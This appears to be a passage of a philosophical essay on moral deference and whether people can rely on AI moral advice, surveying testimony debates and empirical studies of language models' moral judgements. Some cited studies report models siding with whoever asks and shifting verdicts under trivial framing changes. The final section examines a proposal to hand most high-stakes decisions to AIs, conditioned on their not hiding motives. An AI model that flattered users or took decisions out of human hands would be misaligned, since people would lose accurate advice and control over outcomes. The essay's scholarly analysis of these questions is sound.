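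Sliwa thinks they would do no better by reflecting further instead. The same self-interest could influence their further thinking, and they can't easily tell how much to correct for it. In another of her cases, Susan wonders whether her friends are teasing a new girl or bullying her. If Susan tries to allow for her loyalty to them, she may overcorrect and treat harmless jokes as cruelty. Reflecting after receiving advice can be even worse, because it gives people a chance to explain away an unwelcome answer.

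The adviser may also be better at drawing a certain distinction. Someone who often can't tell whether an email is rude may have a friend who can, and people who grew up with several siblings may notice unfairness that an only child misses. Sliwa compares this to reading X-rays, which takes practice. A trainee who relies on her supervisor in hard cases gets the diagnosis right and gradually learns to see what the supervisor sees. If moral perception works the same way, deferring might sometimes build the skill that pessimists expect it to weaken, though only if the person looks at the case again after getting the answer.

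Judith has the same reason to distrust herself as Tom and Sara. She is exhausted, and the permissive answer would free her evenings. But an impartial adviser can't remove a bias that has already shaped the question. If she describes the gas and the wandering in detail but forgets to mention how content her father is in his own kitchen, she will get an impartial verdict based on a slanted account. Ruth could visit and see for herself, whereas the AI has only what Judith types.

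In an example from Karen Jones, Peter lives in a cooperative house that admits new members only by unanimous agreement. The women in the house have rejected several men as sexist. Peter is firmly opposed to sexism but bad at recognising it unless it is blatant, and he often can't follow the women's reasons. He thinks it would be irresponsible simply to trust them, concludes that the house is making unjust decisions, and moves out. Jones thinks he should have taken their word.

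Wiland (1999), reviewing Jones's article, doubts that taking the women's word would have been moral deference. Peter might have learned from them only that a candidate treated men and women differently, and then condemned this by his own principles. But Jones had already argued that sexism means unjustified differential treatment, so anyone who accepts that a man is sexist accepts a moral claim. Jones's argument seems right for the cases that baffle Peter, where he can see how the man behaved but not what is wrong with it. Wiland also doubts that taking the women's word would have changed what Peter did, since he might have preferred to live somewhere that decided by majority vote. Jones (1999), in *Reply to Wiland*, answers that Peter left because he wanted no part in unjust decisions, and that he would not have thought them unjust if he had believed the women.

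Wiland prefers to speak of moral advice rather than moral testimony, because advice tells a person what to do. Jones regards advice as a kind of testimony that demands more of the speaker. The women can tell Peter that a man is sexist without knowing much about Peter, but someone who tells him what he should do, all things considered, usually has to know a good deal about his life and values. Jones therefore thinks advice is appropriate mainly between people who are close. By that standard, it would be more appropriate for an AI system to tell Judith that a promise made before an illness still has some weight than to tell her to sign the papers.

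### Sreenivasan's plea

Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, concedes much less than Enoch, who grants that something is fishy about deference. In his example, a man's poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview and needs somewhere to stay. The man has a tiny flat and a baby. He could offer his cousin the floor, pay for a modest hotel, or ask a friend with more room to take him in. He has no idea whether generosity requires paying for the hotel, so he asks Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity. She says it doesn't. He believes her because she is reliable, but he still can't see why it is true.

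Sreenivasan agrees that it would have been better if the host had understood this for himself. But if he has tried and can't, he can only defer to Gina, guess, or do nothing. None of these will give him understanding, so the value of understanding gives him no reason to choose one over another. Sreenivasan thinks the host therefore has no reason not to defer, whereas most defenders of deference would say that he has some reason, but that his reason to get the answer right outweighs it.

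Now suppose that the host could work out the answer, and that this would be his best option. If he defers anyway, he makes a mistake, but Sreenivasan thinks the mistake is deciding not to work out the answer. The host would have made the same mistake by guessing, so Sreenivasan concludes that the objection is not to deference as such. This argument is less persuasive. A student who copies an essay and a student who hands in random sentences have both failed to write one, but a teacher may still object to the copying itself. Pessimists also tend to have in mind cases like this one, where a competent adult could have thought for herself and didn't. Sreenivasan has shown that deferring is no worse than guessing, which few pessimists would deny.

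The argument about the host who can't understand is stronger. It applies to Judith if more thought before the deadline wouldn't help her understand, because the chance that she will understand later is no reason to guess now.

Gina's expertise is also narrow. Sreenivasan argues that it is easier to judge generosity reliably than to judge what is right overall, because the latter also involves every other virtue and the conflicts between them. The host must add his own judgement that nothing else matters here. If he is bad at such judgements, his conclusion may be wrong, but it is still more likely to be right than if he had also been wrong about generosity.

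### Lewis's trilemma

If it is fine for Tom and Sara to take their friend's advice, and taking advice is a way of accepting testimony, then it seems false that relying on moral testimony is always in some way wrong. Max Lewis, who defends a moderate pessimism, replies that such examples leave out how the person uses the advice. He considers three ways to fill in this detail and argues that none of them refutes pessimism:

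- **The advice is evidence.** Tom and Sara weigh their friend's opinion against their own thoughts. Their belief doesn't rest solely on her word, so they are not deferring in the sense that troubles pessimists.
- **The advice settles a practical question under difficult conditions.** They defer because the stakes are high, time is short or their own judgement is biased. Pessimists claim only that there is a reason against deferring, and here other reasons outweigh it. Lewis adds that biased people can often treat the advice as evidence, or act on it without fully believing it.
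- **The advice settles how the moral considerations weigh up, and nothing excuses the deference.** Lewis adapts Sliwa's case of Anna, a journalist who can't decide whether to tell her family that she is going somewhere dangerous. Her friend says that she ought to tell them. Anna believes this solely because her friend said it, and will go on believing it until she gets a reason to stop. Lewis finds this as troubling as Eleanor's deference about meat.

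The verdict on Anna is the weakest part of this argument. Sliwa would presumably see nothing wrong with what Anna did, and a reader might feel only that she should have asked her friend why. Lewis challenges optimists to produce a case where deferring seems fine even though nothing outweighs the reason against it. Sreenivasan's host comes close, since the stakes are low and he has time to ask around. But he can't work out the answer himself, which Lewis would count as an excuse. If he could, even Sreenivasan allows that he might be wrong to defer.

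Lewis is right that an example of good advice does not refute the claim that there is a reason against moral deference, since other reasons can outweigh it. But a pessimist can respond this way to almost any example where deference seems fine, by looking for something that outweighs the objection. Most people who ask for moral advice are also pressed for time, personally involved or stuck, so Lewis's exceptions may cover most of the moral deference that adults engage in.

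When deference does seem wrong, Sliwa blames other faults, which would be just as troubling in non-moral cases. A man who asks his rabbi whether he may kill a woman for making him angry is shockingly ignorant. The owner of a disputed Monet can't settle its authenticity by believing whichever expert she happens to ask. A daughter who consults her mother about every hard choice so that she can blame her afterwards is avoiding responsibility. Fileva suspects a dilemma. If a moral question is uncontroversial, the person shouldn't have needed to ask, and if it is controversial, Sliwa herself says they can't rely on the answer. But many questions fall in between, such as Tom and Sara's, which is hard for them even though it isn't publicly controversial.

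### What remains in dispute

Optimists and pessimists about moral testimony agree about many cases. Hills counts Peter among the adults who perhaps should trust testimony, and Fileva accepts that high stakes, as in Enoch's voting example, can justify deference. Covaci argues that the two views in the literature are compatible as they stand.

Knutzen thinks the views of Hills and Enoch conflict only when pushed to extremes. Hills can then seem to hold that relying on moral testimony is almost never acceptable, and Enoch that it is more or less mandatory whenever it would make a person's beliefs more accurate. Knutzen rejects both extremes. Someone who reasonably believes that another person is better placed to judge can be reckless if she refuses to defer. But there is still a presumption in favour of thinking for oneself, and it can matter even when other reasons override it. A man who breaks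 his neighbour's window to rescue a child from a fire does the right thing but may still owe the neighbour a new window. Similarly, a person who was right to defer may still need to think about the question herself.

Sreenivasan would deny that the host owes anything of this kind for having believed Gina. The camps also differ about small gains in accuracy. If Judith's adviser were right 76% of the time and she were right 75%, deciding for herself would be worthwhile as long as *V* exceeded a hundredth of *H*. Knutzen could easily accept that conclusion on a minor matter. Sreenivasan reports Enoch as arguing that working out the answer yourself is never the best option when deferring is more likely to give the right one. On that view, *V* has almost no weight.

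If the care home needs an answer by Friday and Judith knows that her adviser is the better judge, nearly everyone in this debate would let her follow the verdict. If the home will hold the room for a month, Knutzen would have her suspend belief and keep thinking, since she has no urgent need to take the answer on trust. Enoch would presumably see little reason for her father to wait unless another month of thought is likely to make her a better judge than her adviser.

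## How could an AI's moral reliability be established?

Enoch trusts Alon about the new war because he came to agree with Alon about earlier ones. Judith has no such history with the AI. To build one, she would have to ask it moral questions and judge whether its answers were right, and it isn't obvious how she could do that.

### The credentials problem

The credentials problem is that Judith can check the AI's record only if she can tell which moral verdicts are correct, and if she can tell that, she seems not to need the AI. Waiting to see how things turn out will not solve the problem, because her father could be happy in the home even if it was wrong to move him.

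Howell thinks people can escape the dilemma by testing an adviser on questions they can answer themselves and then deferring on questions they can't. Judith knows it would be wrong to empty her father's bank account, or to lock him in his bedroom all day while she goes to work. If Ruth judges such cases well, Judith has some reason to trust her on a harder one.

This works for Ruth because the same concern for a frightened old man probably guides her in easy and hard cases alike. A language model might instead get the easy answers by repeating what people often say in its training text, such as that it is wrong to steal from the helpless. A system that picks out what matters in a case and one that repeats majority opinion would both answer every easy question correctly, so Judith couldn't tell which she had, however many easy questions she asked. In a slave-owning society, a system that repeated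 majority opinion would have been right about murder and theft but wrong about slavery.

A long record of correct answers is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If the AI answers 20 questions without a mistake, Judith can be 95% confident that its error rate on questions of that kind is below about 14%. After 300 correct answers, the figure falls to about 1%. Both figures hold only if future questions resemble the ones she asked, but she wants help with different kinds of questions.

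Howell next suggests relying on other people's assessments. Most people trust scientists because of the institutions they work for and the journals they publish in, and know only by testimony that these are any good. At the highest levels of science, a few experts vouch for one another, and outsiders still defer to them.

Judith could likewise rely on ethicists who had assessed the AI. But outsiders have some check on scientists who vouch for one another, because they can see that vaccines prevent disease and that aircraft fly, and they have no comparable check on ethicists. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early system that a medical ethicist trains by judging how a doctor should respond in various cases. The system then predicts what that ethicist would advise in new cases. It cannot learn from two trainers who disagree, so a doctor who relies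 on it is relying on one person's judgement. Today's models learn from far more people, so any one person's mistakes affect them less, but they can still learn mistakes that most people share.

Judith might instead trust the AI without checking it first, as Howell's tourist trusts a stranger's directions. But Howell notes that many philosophers think people usually have background information that supports trusting such sources. A stranger in the street probably lives nearby and has no reason to lie. Judith knows much less about how an AI arrives at a moral verdict, and tests of current models give her specific reasons for caution.

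### A proof that a computer can check

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, also confirmed the result with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

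People can accept this result without knowing how often Claude is right about mathematics. Even if nine out of ten of its attempted proofs were wrong, one that passed the check would still be a proof. People who cannot follow the proof rely on the checking program, and on experts who confirm that the statement proved is the Riemann hypothesis. The program and the statement are both much easier to examine than 17 million lines of argument.

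A computer could check part of a moral argument too. Suppose the AI argues that a daughter may override her father's earlier wish if following it would put him in serious danger, that following this wish would put him in such danger, and that Judith may therefore move him. A program could confirm that the conclusion follows, but not that the first premise is true, and Judith's brother may well reject that premise. Mathematicians cannot prove their axioms either, but nearly all of them accept the same ones, so a proof gives them a reason to accept the theorem. By contrast, someone who dislikes the conclusion of a valid moral argument can often reasonably reject one of its premises.

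The lack of a checker also makes it harder to train models to reason well about ethics. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) finds that training models to reward their own moral arguments makes them decisive but easily swayed. The paper distinguishes a verdict that stays the same when the options are reordered from one that is unaffected by how the user slants the story. It tests for the second by measuring how often a model sides with the person asking, across 1,391 everyday requests for advice. A decisive model could still give Judith whichever verdict her description of the case favors.

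### Advice that people like

Most research on current models measures something easier to observe than whether their verdicts are true. The best-known studies measure how highly people rate the advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 US adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by humans without knowing which were which. The raters preferred GPT-4's evaluations, but the human ones came from university students. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes the preference to the style of the answers.

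In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's moral advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' questions in the New York Times column The Ethicist. Lay people who did not know the source rated GPT-4o's advice above Appiah's on qualities that included trustworthiness and correctness. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns.

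They avoided this problem by choosing 20 dilemmas that appeared after GPT-4's release. They also gave the model one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that differences in style would matter less. Their raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 MBA students, and 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher for usefulness than Appiah's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When raters saw both replies side by side, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, and the result is compatible with a true figure from about a third to three quarters.

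These ratings show that GPT-4 can write advice that people, including some experts, find about as useful as a distinguished philosopher's, but not that the advice is right. A rater who calls an answer correct is mainly reporting that she agrees with it, and Judith might give high marks to any thoughtful answer that let her stop worrying.

### Agreement with other people

Researchers more often compare a model's verdicts with human ones. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated language models' ethical competence. In 52 of them, researchers scored verdicts against a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. *Position* (2026) similarly concludes that existing tests mainly assess whether models reproduce the distribution of human values.

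Snoswell and colleagues consider this a poor test except in extreme cases. Reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, so researchers have to combine their answers, and different methods produce different standards. The combined answers may also be inconsistent. Suppose three people agree that Judith may move her father only if he is in serious danger and serious danger would justify overriding his wish. The first thinks that both conditions hold. The second thinks he is in serious danger but that this would not justify the move. The third thinks serious danger would justify the move but doubts that the danger is serious. Two of the three then believe that he is in serious danger, two believe that serious danger would justify the move, and two believe that she may not move him. A model that agreed with the majority every time would contradict itself.

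Agreement with human judges is also the wrong target for anyone hoping that an AI might judge better than people do. If a model's answer differed from theirs because it took account of something they had missed, the test would count that answer as a mistake.

A high correlation between an AI's moral ratings and people's can hide clear differences. Matthew Grizzard's team compared 940 people's ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with predictions from two ChatGPT models, one of them GPT-4o. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the two sets of ratings were highly correlated but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. A high correlation requires only that the ratings rise and fall together, so a thermometer that always reads ten degrees too high correlates perfectly with an accurate one.

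Most tests also make the task too easy. Researchers usually pick out the morally relevant facts and write them into a short case, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99% of the work for the model. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, found that models outperformed lay people on such cases, but the result may overstate the models' skill. Only three of the 69 papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. That ability could be crucial for Judith, because she forgot to mention how content her father is in his own kitchen, and a good adviser would ask about his life at home.

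Snoswell and colleagues would instead test whether a model is reasonable. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range and be supported by adequate reasons, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. They draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people who disagree about morality should aim to cooperate on fair terms. This standard doesn't require a list of correct answers to hard questions, but meeting it doesn't show that a model's verdicts are correct. Judith and her brother could both meet it while disagreeing about the move, even though at most one of them is right.

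### The quality of the reasoning

Judith may learn more about a model's moral reliability from its reasoning than from its verdicts. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that reaches the right answer for the wrong reasons is highly unreliable in new situations. They tested the explicit moral reasoning of open models and found persistent weaknesses and large differences between models.

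For MoReBench, one of the most ambitious tests of this kind, professional philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis of each of 1,000 dilemmas should cover. An AI judge decides which points a model's answer satisfies. Leading models scored only about 60% to 75%, but Zhu and Lazar argue that these scores understate the models' ability (*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, 2026). They had models write the checklists themselves. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the lists by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro included between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points.

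Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' 11,450 points were too specific by the benchmark's own rules, for example because they required a particular line of argument. After AI systems reworded the points, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. However, more general points are easier to satisfy, and GPT-5.4, which proposed the changes, was also one of the models scored.

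Much smaller models did strikingly well. Llama 3.1 8B captured 86.2% of the philosophers' content in its checklists, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers scored only 53.5. Listing the relevant considerations therefore seems fairly easy for language models. Judith could already list them, but needed help weighing them. Howell's Sam, who had defended two opposed moral theories, would write excellent checklists and still not know what to do. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method cannot fully test whether a model's recommendation fits its weighing of the considerations.

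In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues compared models' reasons with their choices. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including one about a man who could steal a drug to save his wife, and collected more than 600 responses. AI judges classified the reasoning by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment through following social rules to applying universal principles. About 86% of the responses were in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for humans.

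The models' reasons and choices mostly matched, with an association of 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that seemed lower-stage. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to sound like mature moral thinkers without reasoning like them.

This explanation is possible, but the mismatch is hard to interpret. Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons people give, and someone at a high stage could defend either stealing the drug or not stealing it. Kasat and colleagues also admit that developers may train models to use the language that defines the top stages. Their study measures whether the reasons a model gives fit its choices, but bad reasons can also fit a choice.

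A model's stated reasons may also have had no influence on its verdict. None of the papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey tested for this. If the desperation in Judith's message produced the permissive verdict, the AI's good argument about safety doesn't help her predict how it will judge the next case. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) scores how well a model defends its verdicts on 200 ambiguous dilemmas against critical questions. This is a more demanding test of argument, but Alastair, who has an answer to every objection, would pass it and still be wrong.

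### Mistakes that show without an answer key

Some tests can reveal unreliability even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose the AI approves of the move when Judith labels her options "Case 1" and "Case 2" but condemns it when she labels them "(A)" and "(B)". One of those answers must be wrong. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to such trivial changes. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that adding morally irrelevant text or images with a positive or negative emotional tone could shift models' judgements by more than 30%.

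Such tests give an upper bound on a model's accuracy. Suppose researchers ask a set of yes-or-no questions in two versions that differ only in some irrelevant detail, and the model changes its answer on a fraction *f* of them. It can be right only once in each of those pairs, so its accuracy is at most 1 − *f*/2. A model that changes its answer on 30% of the questions can be at most 85% accurate. If a model never changes its answer, its accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

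Changes that might be morally relevant are harder to interpret. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on variations of 302 dilemmas. Some variations spelled out the benefits of breaking a moral rule, some described suffering vividly, and others replaced a stranger with someone close, like a family member. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of similar size, but people responded most to personal relationships, while most models responded most to benefits. These shifts don't show that either group was mistaken, since many people think a parent may do more for her own child than for a stranger.

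The results do give a reason to doubt that an AI's record on familiar cases will carry over to new ones. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not always change its judgement as they did when the circumstances changed. Judith could find that the AI agrees with her about ten ordinary family problems and still not know how it would respond to the one detail that makes her father's case unusual.

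A model's good record may not hold after an update either. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Ruth's outlook is unlikely to change overnight, but a company could replace the model behind Judith's app without her noticing. Published tests also lag behind the models people use. *ABHBench* (November 2026) reports results for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all released before mid-2025. Newer models may judge considerably better, but they need to be tested separately.

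### Evidence of true verdicts

None of these studies measures how often a model's verdicts on hard moral questions are true. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas and colleagues (2026) want researchers to study how and why a model produces acceptable answers, not just whether it does. UAB, one co-author's university, quotes them as calling proof of competence "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". A system that responds to what matters in familiar cases is more likely to do so in new ones than a system that has only learned which answers people accept.

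Researchers would still need some idea of what matters, so this does not avoid the credentials problem entirely. But people agree more often about which considerations are relevant than about verdicts. Judith and her brother both think that their father's wish counts and that the gas is dangerous, so they could agree that an AI was ignoring something important even if they disagreed about what it should conclude.

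Judith could also test the AI much as Enoch came to trust Alon, by seeing whether she later agrees with it. She would have to keep its answers from influencing her, perhaps by asking Ruth to keep them until she had made up her mind. Suppose she did this for 20 decisions over a year. If the AI's answers matched her settled view 18 times, and her first reactions matched it only 14 times, she would have some evidence that the AI was better than her first reactions at identifying what her values implied.

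Testing an AI's answers against a person's own settled view would support derivative deference, because that view is a good guide to what her values imply. It would not support foundational deference, because if the AI told her to adopt a value she had never held and she kept judging by her old ones, the test would count its answer as a mistake even if the new value was correct.

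## Would proven reliability make deference acceptable?

Suppose researchers solve the credentials problem, and everyone knows that an AI judges moral questions better than people do. On questions like Judith's, the AI is right 95% of the time and she is right 75%. No current system has shown anything like this, but the assumption helps separate objections to the adviser from objections to deference itself. Howell thinks there would still be something less than ideal about people who simply deferred to a Google Morals they knew to be reliable.

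Refusing to defer is riskier when the AI is reliable. If Judith decided a hundred such questions herself, she would make about 20 more mistakes than the AI, and Enoch's argument from risk gets stronger as that number grows. Whether she should hesitate anyway depends on which of the pessimists' objections still hold.

### Objections that lapse and objections that remain

If the AI is proven reliable, its credentials are no longer in doubt. It also matters less that Judith's brother disagrees with the AI, because he and Judith both know that it is the better judge. Davia and Palmira's explanation, that deference looks odd between equals, doesn't apply either, because the AI is a better judge than Judith.

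Even with a reliable adviser, Judith would still lack understanding, because a "yes" from an excellent judge contains no more reasons than a "yes" from a poor one. An excellent judge might also be an excellent teacher, so Judith could probably get good reasons by asking for them. But she would have less incentive to ask, because examining the arguments of an adviser that is nearly always right seldom changes what she does, while examining those of a fallible one might catch a mistake.

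Reliability also leaves a poor fit between belief and character. Howell imagines a psychopath who becomes good at preventing needless suffering because he knows that preventing it is good, yet stays indifferent to it. A more accurate source would improve his conduct without making him care. Reliability does weaken one part of Howell's objection. He worries that people who defer will seem unpredictable, but if Gary's neighbours know that he always follows a consistent and reliable app, they can predict what he will do by consulting it themselves.

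Proven reliability may increase the loss of shared moral work. Fileva and Knutzen value ordinary people's judgement partly because it helps a community find the truth, but one more opinion adds little when everyone can consult a far more reliable AI. People would then have less reason to consult each other and more reason to rely on the same system. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) considers the courts, where human judges who apply a law to particular people must keep asking whether the law is a good one. If an AI decided the cases instead, fewer people would have occasion to ask, even if its verdicts were exactly the same.

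| Objection | If people know the AI is reliable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can establish the adviser's credentials | Lapses | The assumption supplies them |
| The adviser is only the hearer's equal | Lapses | The AI judges better than she does |
| The hearer lacks understanding | Remains | Accuracy adds no reasons to a verdict |
| The belief fits poorly with her character | Remains | Accuracy does not change what she feels or wants |
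| The community loses shared moral work | May grow | More people rely on one source, and less on each other |

### Whose values does the AI apply?

An AI could be reliable about what follows from Judith's values, or about which values she ought to have. The best-known proposal for an artificial moral advisor, *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu 2017), is mainly about the first kind of reliability. It starts from the observation that people often fall short of their own standards. For example, someone who cares about animals might buy the eggs with the greenest packaging because she has no time in the supermarket to find out how the hens lived. The advisor would gather the facts and rank her options by how well they met the moral criteria she had given it. If she could not state her criteria, it would ask her about various cases and infer them from her answers.

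Giubilini and Savulescu model their advisor on philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer gives everyone the same verdict, but the advisor's verdicts are conditional on the user's own principles. They argue that it would therefore respect and even enhance people's autonomy. Their paper predates today's chatbots, but *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* treats it as the founding model for a system built from several language models.

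Relying on such an advisor is derivative deference, which Howell finds less troubling than the foundational kind. But an advisor could apply a user's values perfectly and still give terrible advice. A man who thinks that foreigners' suffering hardly counts would get advice that gives it hardly any weight. To prevent this, Giubilini and Savulescu would have a group of moral experts install basic filters that stop the advisor from recommending, for example, killing or stealing. Where a filter operates, the advisor is no longer applying the user's values. Giubilini and Savulescu compare the filters to the basic principles that liberal societies enforce even on people who don't accept them.

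The two kinds of advisor also overlap in other ways. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine a version for people who want to be good Catholics but do not know which principles to apply. Such a user's deference is derivative in that it serves her own commitment to Catholicism, but she may be taking each particular principle on trust. Giubilini and Savulescu also expect the advisor to give answers that strike its users as wrong, and they count this as a strength. A utilitarian who learns that her principles require her to give away half her income might decide to give a third, or might conclude that she is not a utilitarian after all. In either case she corrects her own values, and the advisor only shows her what they imply. But Giubilini and Savulescu also hope that the advisor might suggest other values and "perhaps even" act as a persuader.

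An AI that corrected people's values could do more good than one that only applied them, at least for people whose values were badly wrong. But its verdicts would also fit those people's characters worst. If someone who has never cared about foreigners accepts on an AI's word that they matter as much as his neighbours, he gains a true belief that nothing else in his character supports. The AI's proven reliability gives him a strong reason to accept the belief, but his feelings would still have to change a good deal to match it.

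### Reasons that nobody can follow

As Landes and colleagues point out, people can learn things by deference that they could never check, whereas what they can see for themselves depends on their patience, knowledge and ability. An AI that judged far better than people might sometimes reach a verdict for reasons that no person could follow.

Some reasons would be hard to follow only because there were so many. Suppose an AI recommends a rule for allocating hospital beds after weighing its effects on 40,000 patients. Nobody could keep all of those effects in mind, but each would be familiar, such as a longer wait or the loss of a kidney. People could understand what kind of thing made the rule fair and test it on a ward of ten patients. They would have to trust the AI only to add up the effects correctly.

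Other reasons might be unfamiliar at first and become clear with practice. Landes and colleagues cite research in which professional Go players improved after studying how AI programs played, and they suggest that artificial moral advisors might similarly offer people new ways of thinking. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because a Go player can find out whether a strange move wins the game and there is no comparable test for moral advice.

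If no human could ever understand the reason for a moral verdict, the objection from understanding is much weaker, because refusing the verdict would not bring anyone closer to understanding it. By Sreenivasan's argument, people would then have the least reason to refuse to defer where the AI was furthest ahead of them. They would also lose the most by deferring there, because no human could explain the verdict or find mistakes in it. When Judith takes a doctor's word about her father's illness, she can suppose that some doctors understand it, and they can explain the diagnosis to one another and find mistakes in it.

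Being unable to follow an AI's reasons matters more when following its advice would harm other people. If an AI told a man that he ought to give up his career, for reasons he could not follow, he could reasonably decide to trust it. If it told a government to move a village, the villagers would want to know why, and the officials could say only that the AI was usually right. Even if the decision were correct, the people who lost their homes would have no reasons to examine or dispute. It would also be hard to assume that the AI was reliable in such cases, because its record would come from questions that people could understand.

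### A mistake that everyone shares

Deferring to a reliable AI can make each person more accurate but the group's majority verdict less accurate. In the earlier example, 101 independent judges were each right 60% of the time, and their majority was right about 98% of the time. If they all adopted the answers of an AI that is right 95% of the time, each judge would be right far more often, but the majority's accuracy would fall from about 98% to 95%.

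Mistakes are also harder to correct when everyone has adopted the AI's answer, because nobody has the right one. When 101 independent judges get a question wrong by majority vote, more than forty of them will almost always have the right answer, and they may eventually persuade the rest.

One reply is that people's errors are not independent either. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), by the pseudonymous utilitarian Bentham's Bulldog, quotes the philosopher Evan Williams's challenge to name one past society that did not oppress people on irrelevant grounds, fight unnecessary wars and approve of torture. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be very suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error. In the societies Williams describes, most people made the same mistakes at the same time, often because they had learned them from each other.

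A modest amount of shared prejudice reverses the result. Suppose prejudice affects one question in ten, and each person has only a 20% chance of being right about those questions. To keep the average at 60%, each person must be right about 64% of the time on the unaffected questions. The majority will then be right on nearly all of the unaffected questions and almost none of the affected ones, or about 90% overall. The AI, which is right 95% of the time, is now the better guide for the group as well as for each member.

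This is a good reason to consult the AI, but it doesn't justify giving up independent judgment. In the original example, if the AI's errors were also unrelated to the majority's, both would be wrong on only about one question in a thousand. They would disagree on about seven in a hundred, and the majority would be right on about five of those. A community that formed its own view first could therefore look for the AI's mistakes among the disagreements. It would lose this advantage if people asked the AI before thinking, or if the AI had learned their prejudices from their writing and made the same mistakes.

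Bentham's Bulldog suggests another safeguard, though mainly to stop any one company from promoting its own interests. Before acting on a plan, governments could require leading AIs from different companies to agree on it. If three AIs were each right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong about once in 8,000 questions. But systems trained on similar data may have the same blind spots, according to an AI-generated critique that a reader posted on the site of Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay. Their agreement would then be much weaker evidence than if their errors were independent.

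### Handing over decisions

In a June 2026 essay, Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should eventually go well beyond taking moral advice from AIs and let them make most high-stakes decisions, because AIs could be more virtuous than people, much more intelligent, and fast enough to manage a period of very rapid technological change. Bentham's Bulldog wants these AIs to reflect on moral questions and revise their values in response to arguments, because an AI that locked in the values of the early 21st century would also lock in that period's mistakes.

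Much of the argument depends on how much could be lost through moral error. Philosophers disagree, for example, about what makes one population better than another. On one theory, the better population is the one with more total well-being. On another, adding a happy person is an improvement only if their life is above a certain level. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that a future designed to be ideal on the second theory might have about 1% of the value possible on the first, and that one designed to be ideal on the first might be actively bad on the second. If the future could contain enormous numbers of people or digital minds, a mistake on this question could outweigh everything else people got right.

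The proposal sets six conditions for AIs to take over most decisions. There should be strong evidence that they are not hiding motives of their own. They should be skilled at philosophy, have stable preferences, remain willing to change their values for good reasons, and be far more intelligent than people. They should also have made good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company, followed by a period in which people made the most important decisions in consultation with them.

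Bentham's Bulldog predicts that if people stayed in charge and AIs only advised them, people would ignore the advice when it mattered most. If AIs announced that the suffering of wild animals was one of the world's great moral problems, many people would not believe them, and many who did would not care enough to act. Disbelieving the AIs is a refusal to defer, but the failure to act would remain even if everyone deferred, just as many people who decide that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. The prediction is about verdicts that are unwelcome and expensive to act on, so people's willingness to follow an AI's advice on everyday dilemmas would not show that the prediction was mistaken.

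The prediction also creates a difficulty for the proposal, because people who would reject the verdict about wild animals are supposed to give power to the AIs that would act on it. Bentham's Bulldog answers that people already leave the future to later generations whose values they do not share, and that a chief executive may hand over to a more capable successor despite some differences. People sometimes accept a procedure while expecting to dislike some of its results, as when they submit a dispute to a court. But they may withdraw their consent when the results arrive, and the essay recommends that an early handover be reversible.

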